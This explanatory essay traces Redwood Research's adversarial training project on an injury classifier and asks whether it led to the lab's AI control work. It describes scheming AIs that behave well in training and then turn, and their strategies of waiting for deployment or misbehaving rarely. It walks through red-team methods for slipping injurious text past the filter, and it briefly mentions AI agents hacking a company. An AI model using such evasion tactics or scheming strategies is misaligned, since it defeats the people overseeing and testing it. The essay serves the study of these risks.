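# Redwood Research's adversarial training project and the origins of AI control

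## What are the adversarial training project and AI control, and how might one have led to the other?

Redwood Research is a nonprofit organization in Berkeley, California, that studies the risk of powerful AI systems acting against the people who build and use them. It began this work in mid-2021. In a question-and-answer session that October, it said it had ten people, including Nate Thomas as chief executive and Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer. Thomas served on the board with Paul Christiano, who ran a theory group called the Alignment Research Center, and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Five years later, Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists advice to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a joint investigation, published in August 2026, of how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face over several days.

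In its first project, on adversarial training, Redwood Research tried to build a text filter that would almost never miss a description of an injury, but did not succeed. By late 2023 it was promoting something much broader in scope, AI control, which is an approach to using AI systems safely even if they are hostile. Whether the adversarial training project helped cause the work on AI control depends a good deal on what "cause" means and on some assumptions both projects shared.

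### The ideas behind both projects

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue any text it receives. In mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Redwood's first experiments had a model continue an opening passage. A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a few sentences of fiction, and returns a probability that it belongs to some category, such as text in which somebody suffers an injury. Whoever uses the classifier has to choose a cut-off, or threshold, for that probability. A conservative threshold rejects an output unless the classifier is almost sure it is safe, say 99 per cent sure, so it also rejects plenty of harmless text.

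Developers usually judge a model by its average performance, which is a poor guide where one mistake could be a disaster. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the paper from Redwood's first project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) called the goal of avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment "high-stakes reliability". The system must also still do its job well, or one that refused every request would count as perfect. The researchers assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one but cannot check every output. Reviewers might check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the finished system produces hundreds of millions. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 outputs and reviewers check 30,000. They have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and the system will fail roughly a thousand times in its first hundred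 million outputs.

Adversarial training is one response to this problem. A team searches for inputs on which the model fails badly and then trains the model on them, usually over several rounds. Redwood called these inputs adversarial examples. In most similar research on image recognition, the term means a picture with a very small alteration, but Redwood used it for any text, newly written or altered, that the classifier misjudged. The method is limited by how good the search is, because the model never trains on kinds of failure that nobody finds.

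Both projects also developed around a fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers meant to give it. Scheming is a worse case, in which the AI behaves well because doing so serves hidden aims that it means to pursue later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, used the word for AIs that perform well in training as a way of gaining power afterwards, and put the chance of this at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model with enough awareness of its own situation, trained by ordinary methods. Older texts, including Redwood's own from 2022, say "deceptive alignment". Carlsmith avoided that phrase because people use it for several kinds of deception, including an AI that merely pretends to be better aligned than it is. Scheming makes safety work difficult because a schemer would also behave well on the tests meant to expose it.

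In Redwood's adversarial training project, a system was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to write one more without introducing an injury to any character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. One language model proposed continuations, and a second, the injury classifier, estimated how likely each was to describe an injury. The system kept drawing proposals until one passed. Contractors labelled examples, then looked for injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, and the team retrained it on what they found. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the original aim was a system that never, as far as the team could tell, produced an injurious continuation, and that they fell well short.

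AI control is the attempt to make an AI system safe to use even assuming it is misaligned and trying to cause harm. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned. These precautions have to limit what the AI can do, but they do not have to improve its aims.

### From August 2021 to late 2023

The injury project started about two years before the control paper, and Redwood worked on something else for much of that time. Redwood's own posts date the injury project closely. The main source for the later changes of direction is *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a four-hour conversation released in January 2026 between Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood around December 2021.

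- August 2021: Redwood starts the injury project, following a suggestion from Christiano. In September Redwood Research publishes a description of the work in progress.
- Late 2021: Redwood divides its research in two. Some staff continue with adversarial training, and others take up interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
- May 2022: Redwood Research publishes its first report on the injury project, together with the paper.
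- August 2022: AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, introduces Ziegler as the current lead of Redwood's adversarial training team.
- 17 September 2022: Ziegler publishes the retrospective. Interpretability work carries on through the year.
- Late 2023: Redwood releases its paper on AI control.

More than a year passed between the retrospective and the control paper, so the team that built the classifier did not move straight to control.

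### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The idea that the injury project led to control can mean either of two things. The motivational claim is that disappointment with adversarial training helped move Redwood to control. The conceptual claim is that Redwood learned control's central ideas from the adversarial training work.

Either claim could be true without the other. A team might abandon a method in frustration and then get its next idea from a friend at another organization, in which case the frustration led them to change direction but they learned nothing from it. Or a team might be satisfied with a project and apply what it learned to a new field for an unrelated reason, such as a funder's interest. Evidence that settles one claim can therefore be irrelevant to the other, and an argument that conflates them will look better supported than it is.

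"Disappointment" can also mean several things. In a September 2022 post, dmz was plainly unhappy with the injury project's results but still called adversarial training "one of the most promising routes to solving high-stakes alignment", so the disappointment was with one attempt rather than the method. Some of the regrets Shlegeris described years later were about management. He thought the team should have published sooner, with a lower bar for success, and should have begun with something that took a month. A person with those regrets might want shorter projects on any subject, including adversarial training. The motivational claim, in its plain sense, requires that someone with a say in Redwood's direction lost faith in adversarial training itself, or at least came to think that other work deserved the time more, and did so at least partly because of the injury results.

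### What would count as evidence

The order of events is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is most useful for ruling out explanations. If someone at Redwood had already stated one of control's ideas before August 2021, then nobody there first learned that idea from the injury project, although the project could still have refined it. Testing the motivational claim requires knowing when people held particular opinions, which is harder to establish than when papers appeared. By Shlegeris's account, Redwood thought in late 2021 that the injury project had gone pretty well, a judgement he now considers perhaps premature. Redwood moved some of its people to interpretability at that time, so its first step away from adversarial training came while the team was still pleased with how the project had gone.

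Statements made at the time are valuable because their writers did not know how things would turn out. A memo from 2022 or 2023 that gave the classifier's failures as a reason to change course would strongly support the motivational claim. The best evidence for the conceptual claim would be a project document in which somebody drew one of control's ideas as a lesson from the experiments. Contemporary statements also show what the team expected, which helps in judging how disappointing the results were. In October 2021 Redwood Research was already telling people who asked that the process it was developing would probably not carry over to the problems it really cared about. It expected the process to serve as a baseline for more advanced techniques and to help work out practical details that those techniques shared. Because the team had always meant the project as a first step, its failure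 would have been less of a blow, though they had certainly hoped for a better filter.

Public posts are imperfect evidence because organizations write them partly to impress. Shlegeris recalled feeling pressure to project strength and competence in this period, when Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits. Redwood later added a note to the May 2022 report admitting that its tone had been too positive, so that tone is weak evidence of how the staff felt. The September retrospective deserves more weight. Ziegler wrote it partly to correct the earlier tone and conceded a good deal in it, and so had less reason to feign enthusiasm for the method. But Ziegler also ran the adversarial training team and had a stake in its future, and other people at Redwood may have been less enthusiastic.

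Nearly everything public about why Redwood changed direction comes from later recollection, which is often the only way to learn about private reasons. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded their conversation around the middle of 2025, some four years after the injury project began, and Greenblatt was not yet at Redwood for the project's first months. Shlegeris said of what the team thought it was preparing for, "I wish that I had more data on exactly what we were imagining when." People may also describe past work in terms they adopted later. Shlegeris described the injury project as a contest between a blue team, which defended the classifier, and a red team, meaning people or programs assigned to make a system fail so that its safety can be judged. He compared it with recent classifiers that guard chatbots against users who try to talk them out of their rules, but added that nobody at Redwood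 thought of it that way in 2021. Someone less careful could easily read control into the old project simply because control came next.

The injury project and control also share ideas, since both deal with rare disasters and both ask how a system holds up against something that is trying to beat it. This similarity is suggestive but very general, and it also applies to bank fraud detection. Stronger evidence of a link would be an unusual technique found in both projects, or a hard-won lesson from the injury project that few people elsewhere had drawn. Even a close match could have a common source, because one worry could have produced both projects without either producing the other. Shlegeris worked on both, and Christiano suggested the first and sat on Redwood's board. The May 2022 report from Redwood Research already describes an AI that watches for signs that its training has stopped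 and then turns on its operators, so the worry at the centre of control was in Redwood's thinking while the injury project was still recent.

It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the project. Shlegeris recalled that since 2021 he had been giving talks on what the plan for aligning AI would be if people had to carry it out immediately, and he traced control to a later discussion of the same question. If he remembers correctly, control could have developed from that question without the classifier. But he was giving the talks and working on the classifier in the same year, so their influences are hard to separate.

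A different counterfactual suggests that control did depend on the failure. If the classifier had met its target, Redwood would have had a good reason to stay with adversarial training, and control might have come later or from somebody else. The failure would then be a condition of control because it left people free to do other things, even if it was nobody's motive for working on control. This kind of dependence is real, but it doesn't support the conceptual claim, because the control paper probably also depended on things unrelated to its ideas, such as Redwood's office lease.

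The order of events and the resemblance between the projects are easy to notice from outside, but they aren't enough to prove that adversarial training led to AI control. They fit an account in which Redwood built a filter against rare disasters, found that some failures still got through, and then asked how to stay safe with AIs that nobody can trust. They would support a similar account of interpretability equally well. That work also came before control and disappointed the people doing it, and Shlegeris dates his serious doubts about it to December 2022, three months after the injury retrospective and so closer in time to control. It resembles control too, since one hope for interpretability was that it would let people check whether an AI was plotting against them. The same reasoning would also prove that the talks influenced control.

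## What danger was the classifier project meant to address?

In November 2021, six months before Redwood's paper came out, Paul Christiano explained in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* why he liked the injury project. He warned that he might be biased, since the project was his idea and he sat on Redwood's board. He did not yet know how the experiments would turn out, so the post is a good record of what Redwood's advisers hoped for.

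Christiano saw two main ways for AI to cause a disaster. An AI might be so capable that its supervisors couldn't tell it had done something terrible until it was too late, for instance because they had already carried out the plan it gave them. Or it might behave well in training, while people could still correct it, and turn on them once it was in use or too clever to stop. He thought both were very important and spent most of his time on the first. The classifier project was meant to address the second, which he called a "treacherous turn".

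In an interview that Filan (2021) published in December, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what people want it to do, and compared misaligned AIs to bad employees. He said there might be ten AIs for every human, and that by default they would also run most of the armies that mattered. He did not necessarily imagine an uprising, since he expected people to understand less and less of what was going on and not to push back very hard. If they did push back, he thought violence was more likely. Allowing for the chance that all goes well, he put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10 to 20 per cent of humanity's potential. In its question session that October, Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction this century. The same answer included a guess that twice as much good safety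 research would reduce this to 15 per cent, though its writer admitted to having just made that number up.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano had already divided the alignment problem along similar lines in April 2021, in *Low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If it starts to behave badly, they can correct it before it does anything irreversible. The main remaining difficulty is judging its behaviour well enough to give it the right objective. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can be irreversible, so retraining may come too late.

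He also gave a mathematical version. Suppose an AI makes T decisions, each of which can lose at most ρ in value, and its developers need the time of k decisions to retrain it on new data. Christiano's goal is for the AI's total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to be at most some constant times ρk√T. He measured the loss from each decision as if the AI would behave perfectly from then on, so the total is the sum of the separate losses. An AI that never learned could lose an amount proportional to T. Known results on learning from a stream of data reduce this to √T for simple kinds of model. They don't cover neural networks, the kind of model behind modern AI, but Christiano argued informally that something similar should hold for them.

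A hypothetical example shows when the guarantee stops being useful. Suppose the AI makes a million decisions, each of which can destroy at most a millionth of everything of value. Ignoring the constant, the limit on the loss is 0.1 per cent of the total if the AI is retrained after every decision, and 10 per cent if retraining takes as long as a hundred decisions. But if one decision can destroy everything, the limit is a thousand times the total even with retraining after every decision, so the guarantee is useless.

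Christiano thought low-stakes situations could still be dangerous, because a world full of safeguards could go wrong through thousands of small changes, none of which people understood. He chose to work on the low-stakes part first because he could define it precisely, while he did not yet know quite how to formulate the part about catastrophes. He also expected a good way of judging an AI's behaviour to be useful later in adversarial training.

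Redwood took on the high-stakes part of the problem, which Christiano had put off. Daniel Ziegler told AXRP that Christiano had divided the problem this way, and he placed the injury paper on the high-stakes side. Ziegler thought scheming was mainly a high-stakes problem, because even perfect supervision during training would not rule out an AI that played along and then failed deliberately. But he thought it was partly a supervision problem too, because an AI can also fool supervisors who are bad at telling good actions from bad ones.

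### Making the betrayal happen early

A treacherous turn is dangerous because it comes after training, when nobody can correct it. Christiano proposed provoking it during training instead. Developers would run the AI on many simulated situations that looked like real chances to kill people and take their resources. If the AI took one of these chances, nobody would get hurt, and the developers could adjust the model and continue. They would have to recognise the bad action, so the method relies on good supervision, which Christiano was working on. He wasn't sure that developers should always train on the failures they found, because the model might learn only to pass those particular tests, but he thought they would certainly want to see them.

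The idea dates back to at least May 2016, when Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. An analyst can judge from a record of what the car saw and did whether its behavior was catastrophic. There is no time to ask the analyst on the road, but during training the analyst can judge invented records as well as real ones, so training can begin before the car has driven anywhere.

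With unlimited time, the developers could run the car through every possible situation, penalise it for each catastrophe and repeat until there were none. There are far too many situations for that, so Christiano proposed a second AI, the adversary, to look for the dangerous ones. Whenever the adversary causes a catastrophe, it earns a reward and the car's software gets a penalty. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the car may drive for real. This proposal contains most of Redwood's set-up, but Redwood replaced the crash with an injury in a story and the analyst with contractors, and it relied mainly on people to play the adversary.

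Christiano wrote in 2016 that this approach had serious problems and probably couldn't work on its own. By early 2018 he was arguing that, however hard developers test, their adversary will probably miss some failures. In his example, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so a year of searching finds about two dozen failures and a thousand years finds only about ten more. Once deployed, a model will encounter far more situations than any training procedure can cover, and some of them will trigger the remaining failures. He suggested making the adversary's job easier, for example by giving it interpretability tools or letting it interfere with the model's internal workings as well as its inputs.

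Evan Hubinger, whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, also worked on this problem. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is about models that do well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input in deployment. In October 2021 Redwood Research named relaxed adversarial training as one of the more advanced methods that would be easier to study after the injury project. So the people around Redwood knew before they began that a search for bad inputs can miss some, which is the main weakness of plain adversarial training. The experiments could show how serious this weakness was in practice.

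Christiano also wanted AI companies to have big "adversarial evaluation departments", whose staff would try extremely hard to find inputs on which a powerful model deliberately caused harm, undermined a safety measure or hid what it could do. They could put the model in situations that would never come up in real life, and remove safeguards that would normally stop it. For very powerful models, they would have to start before training had finished, since a model might already be dangerous by the time training ended. He thought this work would go much better if the teams had practised for years on weaker models, and he saw Redwood's project as that kind of practice.

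Such a department could be bad at its job without knowing it, so Christiano wanted somebody to test the red team by looking for artificial cases in which its methods missed a critical problem. In a discussion below the post, he said that the leading companies could realistically have teams of twenty or more people within ten years. If they didn't, he thought the most likely reason would be that people who cared about alignment had put their effort into something else, possibly something better. Even excellent departments wouldn't solve the problem of supervision, because a model much cleverer than its testers could do harm too subtle for them to notice.

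### How an injury came to stand for a catastrophe

In Redwood Research's September 2021 description of the project, Buck Shlegeris explained how filtering fan fiction related to the danger from powerful AI. He imagined a powerful AI that must never do a certain thing, such as kill everyone or deceive its creators. He assumed that people have a trusted way of telling whether a particular output would amount to that. They might think carefully about the output themselves, or use a more elaborate process in which AI systems help them deliberate. Either method would be too slow to use on everything the AI produces. Ziegler and colleagues noted that if the trusted test were fast, it could serve as the filter, and there would be no need to train another.

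The next step is to train a classifier as a fast substitute for the slow test. The classifier can reject many harmless outputs, but it must never pass a dangerous one. In the injury project, the injury classifier was the substitute for the contractors' judgement, which was the slow test.

Finally, developers train the AI itself never to produce anything that the substitute would reject. Redwood would have used the classifier's score as a reward to train a single story-writing model that avoided injuries without a filter. This model would also have needed less computation than the filtered system, which might have to generate several continuations before one passed. The paper covers only the classifier. Christiano said he was unsure whether it was harder to learn a good substitute for the test or to make sure that an AI satisfied it.

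If the slow test misses a kind of catastrophe, even a perfect classifier will learn to miss it too, and won't stop the AI from causing it. Redwood avoided most of this difficulty by choosing injuries, which ordinary people can usually recognise. That made sense for a project about high stakes, since it left the supervision problem to others, but a good result would not have shown how to catch an AI whose plans nobody understood.

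Ziegler and colleagues express the same structure in symbols. For an input x and an output y, c(x, y) is the slow test, which returns true if the output is catastrophic. The system's ordinary performance is R(π) = E[r(x, π(x))], where π(x) is the system's output for x, r is a score for that output, and E is the average over normal inputs. They kept catastrophes separate from performance, rather than giving them an enormous negative score, so that they could use ordinary training to improve performance and adversarial training for a simpler yes-or-no question.

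Redwood Research cared about the quality of the stories because it wanted safety techniques that companies would use. Researchers call the performance that developers give up for safety the "alignment tax", and Ziegler told AXRP that a high tax tempts companies to cut corners. In October 2021, Redwood described its work as a way of making safety techniques less inconvenient. Its theory was that a company will use them if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience, and Redwood was not trying to increase the pressure.

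Nobody had settled how reliable the classifier needed to be. Shlegeris wasn't sure how seriously to take the word "never" and suggested "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". A reliability of 99.99 per cent, for example, has four nines. Christiano wanted as many as possible and had something like ten to thirty in mind. Ten nines would mean one failure in ten billion outputs. To be 95 per cent confident of that from random samples, people would have to label about thirty billion outputs and find no failures, which is impossible. If a strong adversary searches for failures and finds none, that offers some reassurance, but it doesn't show how low the failure rate is.

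The models of 2021 were not capable of killing people, but Shlegeris had several reasons for working on them. He hoped that the techniques would be early versions of the ones people eventually needed. He also wanted humanity to be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the strongest models of the day at every stage on the way to AI as capable as people, which required starting with the models that already existed. Some of his reasons were more mundane, including that the work suited Redwood as a first big public project with language models.

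Ziegler and colleagues said they chose injuries arbitrarily. They wanted a task simple enough for small models, on which they could push reliability unusually high. Christiano thought the task resembled the real problem surprisingly well. A language model needs to learn almost nothing new about the world to recognize an obvious injury, just as a very capable AI would need to learn almost nothing new to recognize that it was killing people. In both cases the task is easy except on the rare, strange inputs that normal training neglects.

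### Why attackers could write anything

The classifier had to filter the output of one story generator, which was not trying to evade it. Ziegler and colleagues encouraged Redwood's contractors to write coherent English, but let them attack the classifier with any continuation they liked, not just the kind this generator was likely to write. A restriction would have been hard to enforce and would have slowed the contractors down. But the main reason was that the researchers thought powerful misaligned systems might deliberately try to evade their filters. They wanted to expose every weakness in the classifier, including those that no existing generator would exploit.

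Ziegler told AXRP that, in a sense, the generator decides what it is likely to write. If it is scheming, it can start producing sentences unlike any it has produced before, so its past output is a poor guide to what the classifier will face. When Redwood measured how hard it was for a person to get a description of an injury past the classifier, it was asking that person to play a scheming generator. Redwood was therefore already assuming a hostile AI when it designed its attacks, and AI control later extended that assumption to the whole system.

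The paper considered two strategies a scheming AI might use. It might wait for clear evidence that it was in use and no longer in training. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that its developers would probably never see it in training, but often enough that it would happen at some point in much heavier use. Ziegler loosely matched Redwood's two measurements to these strategies. The attacks tested how the classifier performed after a sudden change in its inputs, and the failure rate on ordinary stories measured rare failures on familiar inputs.

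The project could not realistically expose every weakness. AXRP quotes an example from the paper in which a model misbehaves only if the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of mathematical fingerprint, begins with 80 zeros in binary. The paper supposed that this might still happen in a large deployment. But a random input would trigger it only about once in 10^24 tries, so no contractor would stumble on it, and it seems too rare to matter unless someone is hunting for such an input.

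Allowing any input also made the classifier's task harder than the one Christiano had described in 2016. At that time he counted an event as catastrophic only if the AI's observations were plausible, so that people had a right to expect the AI to cope with them. By 2021 he was happy for testers to invent implausible situations. That makes sense as a way to test whether an AI has hostile intentions, but a classifier has no intentions, so some of the failures found this way may be oddities that would never matter.

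### Honest mistakes

Christiano's main reservation about the project was that its models were not hostile. When the system let an injury through, it did so by mistake, rather than after waiting for a chance to do something treacherous. He guessed that this made the project less useful by a factor closer to two than to a hundred. He saw the injury problem as an easier version of the long-term one, and expected that giving the attackers AI tools, which would improve over time, would narrow the gap between the two problems.

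Christiano gave no calculation for the factor of two, and his own earlier work gives a reason to think it too generous. In 2018 he had distinguished benign failures, in which an AI handles something new badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He was more hopeful about malign ones, partly because an AI waiting for its chance must in some sense keep checking whether the chance has come, and interpretability tools might detect the checking. That reason for hope doesn't apply to a classifier that misreads a sentence, because it isn't checking for any such chance.

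If that is right, Redwood was trying to eliminate a kind of failure that Christiano didn't think anyone could eliminate. In this respect the injury problem was harder than the real one, so a bad result would be weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looked. The injury problem was also easier in one way, because a schemer might recognise a test and behave well to hide its weaknesses, which the classifier did not do. A good result could therefore have been misleading too. It is hard to combine these two differences into a single discount, and a factor of two seems to express enthusiasm more than an actual estimate.

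Shlegeris had noticed part of the problem by September 2021. He described an early version of the project for Redwood Research in which the team did not count a failure against the classifier if the story generator also didn't understand that anyone had been hurt. In one passage, several priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reads: "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller language models continued the story as if nothing had happened to Fil, so Shlegeris did not count this failure against the classifier. In another passage, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and "It had the effect that you'd expect." The generator seemed to understand this one, and Shlegeris listed it among the classifier's bad failures.

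The rule was meant to keep the project focused on AIs that do harm intentionally, but Shlegeris was unsure about it. Perhaps a cautious classifier should reject whatever it doesn't understand, in which case the passage about Fil would be exactly the kind of failure to study. He also had no precise way to decide whether a model had understood. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues counted any new or worsened injury as a catastrophe, as judged by contractors, regardless of what the model understood, so honest mistakes of the kind Shlegeris had wanted to set aside would count too.

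## How was the injury classifier trained, and how reliable did it become?

Redwood's story generator was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which the team trained further on fan fiction. The team made the injury classifier, which had 304 million parameters, by retraining DeBERTa V3, a Microsoft model for analysing text. For each three-sentence prompt, the system used rejection sampling, which meant it output the first proposed sentence that the classifier scored below a threshold, or nothing if 100 in a row failed.

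The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of the website fanfiction.net. By mistake, the team trained the generator on only the alphabetically first part of the archive, so it learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character asked the narrator's name, an early version generated "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time. Ziegler told AXRP that the team did not fix the mistake because it had already collected so much data with this generator. He thought the mistake might have made the results look better, because the test might cover only the kinds of injury found in spy stories and because a clumsy generator would set a low standard for the filtered stories to match.

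Contractors applied the trusted test c(x, y), where x was the prompt and y was the new sentence. They answered yes if y introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing injury was worse than x suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of y and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries, but damage to skeletons and robots did not. The contractors had to ask how to treat vampires and the Terminator. The system failed whenever c(x, y) was true and the classifier accepted y.

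### How cautious could the filter be?

The team also had to measure how much the filter spoiled the stories. It showed raters two continuations of the same prompt, one from the filtered system π′ and one from the unfiltered generator π, and asked which was better. The quality score was

Q(π′, π) = E[P(π′(x) is preferred to π(x))],

where E is the average over prompts and a tie counts as half a win. A score of 50 per cent means that filtering cost nothing.

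The team wanted the lowest threshold that did little harm to quality. It collected comparisons once, using between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered continuations for each prompt, and worked out which continuations each threshold would have let through. This was faster than asking raters to judge a new batch of stories at every threshold. The team then chose the lowest threshold at which the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for quality stayed above 48 per cent.

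The resulting thresholds were between 0.17 and 0.21 per cent, so a sentence passed only if the classifier's estimated chance of an injury was below about one in 500. These estimates were not accurate probabilities. For instance, the team repeated injurious examples up to five times in training to balance the data, which would tend to raise the estimates. But the filter only needs to rank sentences well enough that injurious ones score above the threshold.

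Ziegler and colleagues then checked quality directly on 5,000 prompts. If the filter rejected all 100 attempts at a prompt, they counted that as a loss for the filter. Raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.3 per cent of the time with the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, and 49.4 per cent with the final one. The margin of error was about 0.7 points for both, so filtering may not have reduced quality, and it is unlikely to have pushed the preference rate more than about 1.5 points below 50 per cent.

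That is a small loss for such a strict filter. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, and 50 to 60 per cent of all the generator's proposals during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because the generator made more attempts on dangerous prompts, such as sword fights, than on safe ones, such as conversations over breakfast.

The filter can reject this many continuations without making the stories much worse because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Filan, who interviewed Ziegler for AXRP, contrasted this with Go, where a player has to keep to a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that on a task with less freedom the team could not have been so cautious without a significant loss of performance. The raters also judged only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler expected a longer story to become rather boring if the filter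 removed every injury.

### Three rounds of attacks

The team used simple rules to find violent passages for the first training set, because a random sample of fan fiction would have contained few injuries. One rule selected passages with "sliced" near a weapon word such as "sword" and no food word such as "bread" nearby. The generator then wrote a new final sentence for each passage, and contractors labelled the result. More than a hundred people supplied labels over the project, though 25 of them did over 95 per cent of the work. Labellers could answer "Unsure", which the team treated as an injury in training to make the classifier more cautious.

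After training the baseline classifier on these examples, the team ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different source of attacks. Ziegler and colleagues report the following amounts of training data, where a snippet is a prompt plus its continuation.

| Source | Training snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Handwritten attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
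| Paraphrased attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote their own prompts and continuations on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once it scored below 5 per cent and they believed it described an injury. Because the score was a number rather than a yes or no, they could see whether each change brought them closer to the threshold.

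Writing by hand was slow, so in the second round the team used GPT-3, a larger language model from OpenAI, to reword the successful attacks. The aim was to change names and details but keep the injury. The team discarded any version the classifier rejected and continued until it had 5 to 10 accepted versions of each snippet. Contractors then labelled these, which took much less time than writing new ones. Only about a fifth contained an injury. In the rest, the rewording had usually removed the injury, so the classifier was right to accept the text.

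In the third round, contractors started with a violent snippet and had two tools for disguising it. One highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. The other offered plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Their main job was to choose replacements that fooled the classifier without removing the injury.

The team recorded one such attack on a classifier that had already been trained on the handwritten examples. At first the narrator expected to search more than a hundred bodies in a building, and the classifier gave a 67 per cent chance of an injury. The attacker replaced the binoculars in the prompt with a rifle and edited the rest of the text, partly by hand and partly by accepting suggestions. After 23 minutes the score was 0.2 per cent, just low enough to pass. By then the narrator was "tearing around like a hundred mummified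 rotting bodies in that maze alone", a phrase that a story generator would not normally write.

The team trained a new classifier after each round. To compare the classifiers fairly, it kept every training set at 166,210 snippets by randomly removing original stories as it added adversarial snippets. The final training set had 18,910 adversarial snippets, about 11 per cent of the total. For each of the four classifiers, the team trained 25 versions with different settings and kept the best.

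An attack counted as successful in training if it scored below 5 per cent, but the finished filter's threshold was about 0.2 per cent, some 25 times stricter. The finished filter may therefore have rejected some of the texts that counted as successful attacks in training.

Other ideas did not help much. Results barely changed when the team repeated the adversarial examples three to five times in training, or when it tried several ways of penalising errors near the threshold more heavily. The team also tried to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed about a snippet. The team wanted it to find injuries that one classifier had missed, but it often found harmless text that one had wrongly rejected, and its attacks became repetitive.

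Redwood had a theoretical reason to doubt that an automatic attacker would work. If a model can reliably recognise injuries that the classifier misses, developers should use that model as the classifier. Filan objected on AXRP that an attacker can still be useful if people label what it finds, since the labels are new information. Ziegler accepted this and said the team had perhaps overstated its case. He still thought that an attacker with the same starting knowledge as the classifier could not reliably produce failures without new data. Such a model could point people to doubtful cases, but they would still have to decide which ones were injuries.

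### How often did ordinary stories fail?

For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence. Two people labelled each one and a third settled disagreements. Injuries appeared in 2,447 snippets, about 2.4 per cent. The table compares the baseline classifier with the one that went through all three rounds. Ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

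| Measure | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Injuries in filtered output | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes per attack, with the tools | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per attack, without them | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Before any adversarial training, filtering with an ordinarily trained classifier and a conservative threshold cut the rate of injuries by a factor of about 800. Adversarial training then made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

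The second row of the table, the failure rate of the whole system, was harder to estimate than the number of injurious snippets the classifier misses, because it also depends on how many attempts the generator makes. Ziegler explained on AXRP that the generator may need twenty attempts at a violent prompt before the classifier accepts one, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Violent prompts therefore contribute more failures than a simple count of misses suggests.

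Counting failures among all accepted snippets can understate how often the finished system fails. Suppose two prompts are equally common, one about breakfast and one about a sword fight, and the generator writes 100 continuations of each. The classifier accepts all 100 breakfast continuations, which are harmless, and only five of the fight continuations, one of which contains an injury. That is one failure in 105 accepted snippets, or about 1 per cent. But the finished system has to output something for every prompt, so half its outputs are about the fight, and a fifth of those contain an injury. Its true failure rate is 10 per cent.

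To correct for this, the team generated 100 more continuations of each prompt and measured the share that the classifier accepted, p(x). It gave each prompt a weight w(x) = 1/p(x) and estimated the failure rate as

F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x),

where c(x, y) is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, and both sums cover only the snippets that the classifier accepted. In the example, each breakfast has a weight of 1 and each fight a weight of 20. The single injury then contributes 20 out of a total of 200, which gives the correct 10 per cent.

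The weights also let the team use one set of labels to test all four classifiers. Labelling fresh output from each filtered system would have been simpler but would have needed four times as many labels. Ziegler admitted on the AXRP podcast that the weighting was partly a fix for a mistake, since the team had already collected the data when it noticed that the obvious calculation gave the wrong quantity.

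These figures are very uncertain because each rests on two failures. The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new test sets at random from the original one and recalculating the rate. Some of those draws contained neither failure, so the intervals start at zero even though the system could fail. The team warned that the intervals were probably too narrow. A prompt could have a weight as high as 100, so if the test missed a few failures on very violent prompts, the true rate could be substantially higher.

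A rough calculation, which is not Redwood's, shows that the test was far too small to tell the two classifiers apart. If the true failure rates were 0.0030 and 0.0022 per cent, people would have to label about six million filtered outputs from each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in separate samples. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 examples at about $10,000, so that comparison would cost about $4 million.

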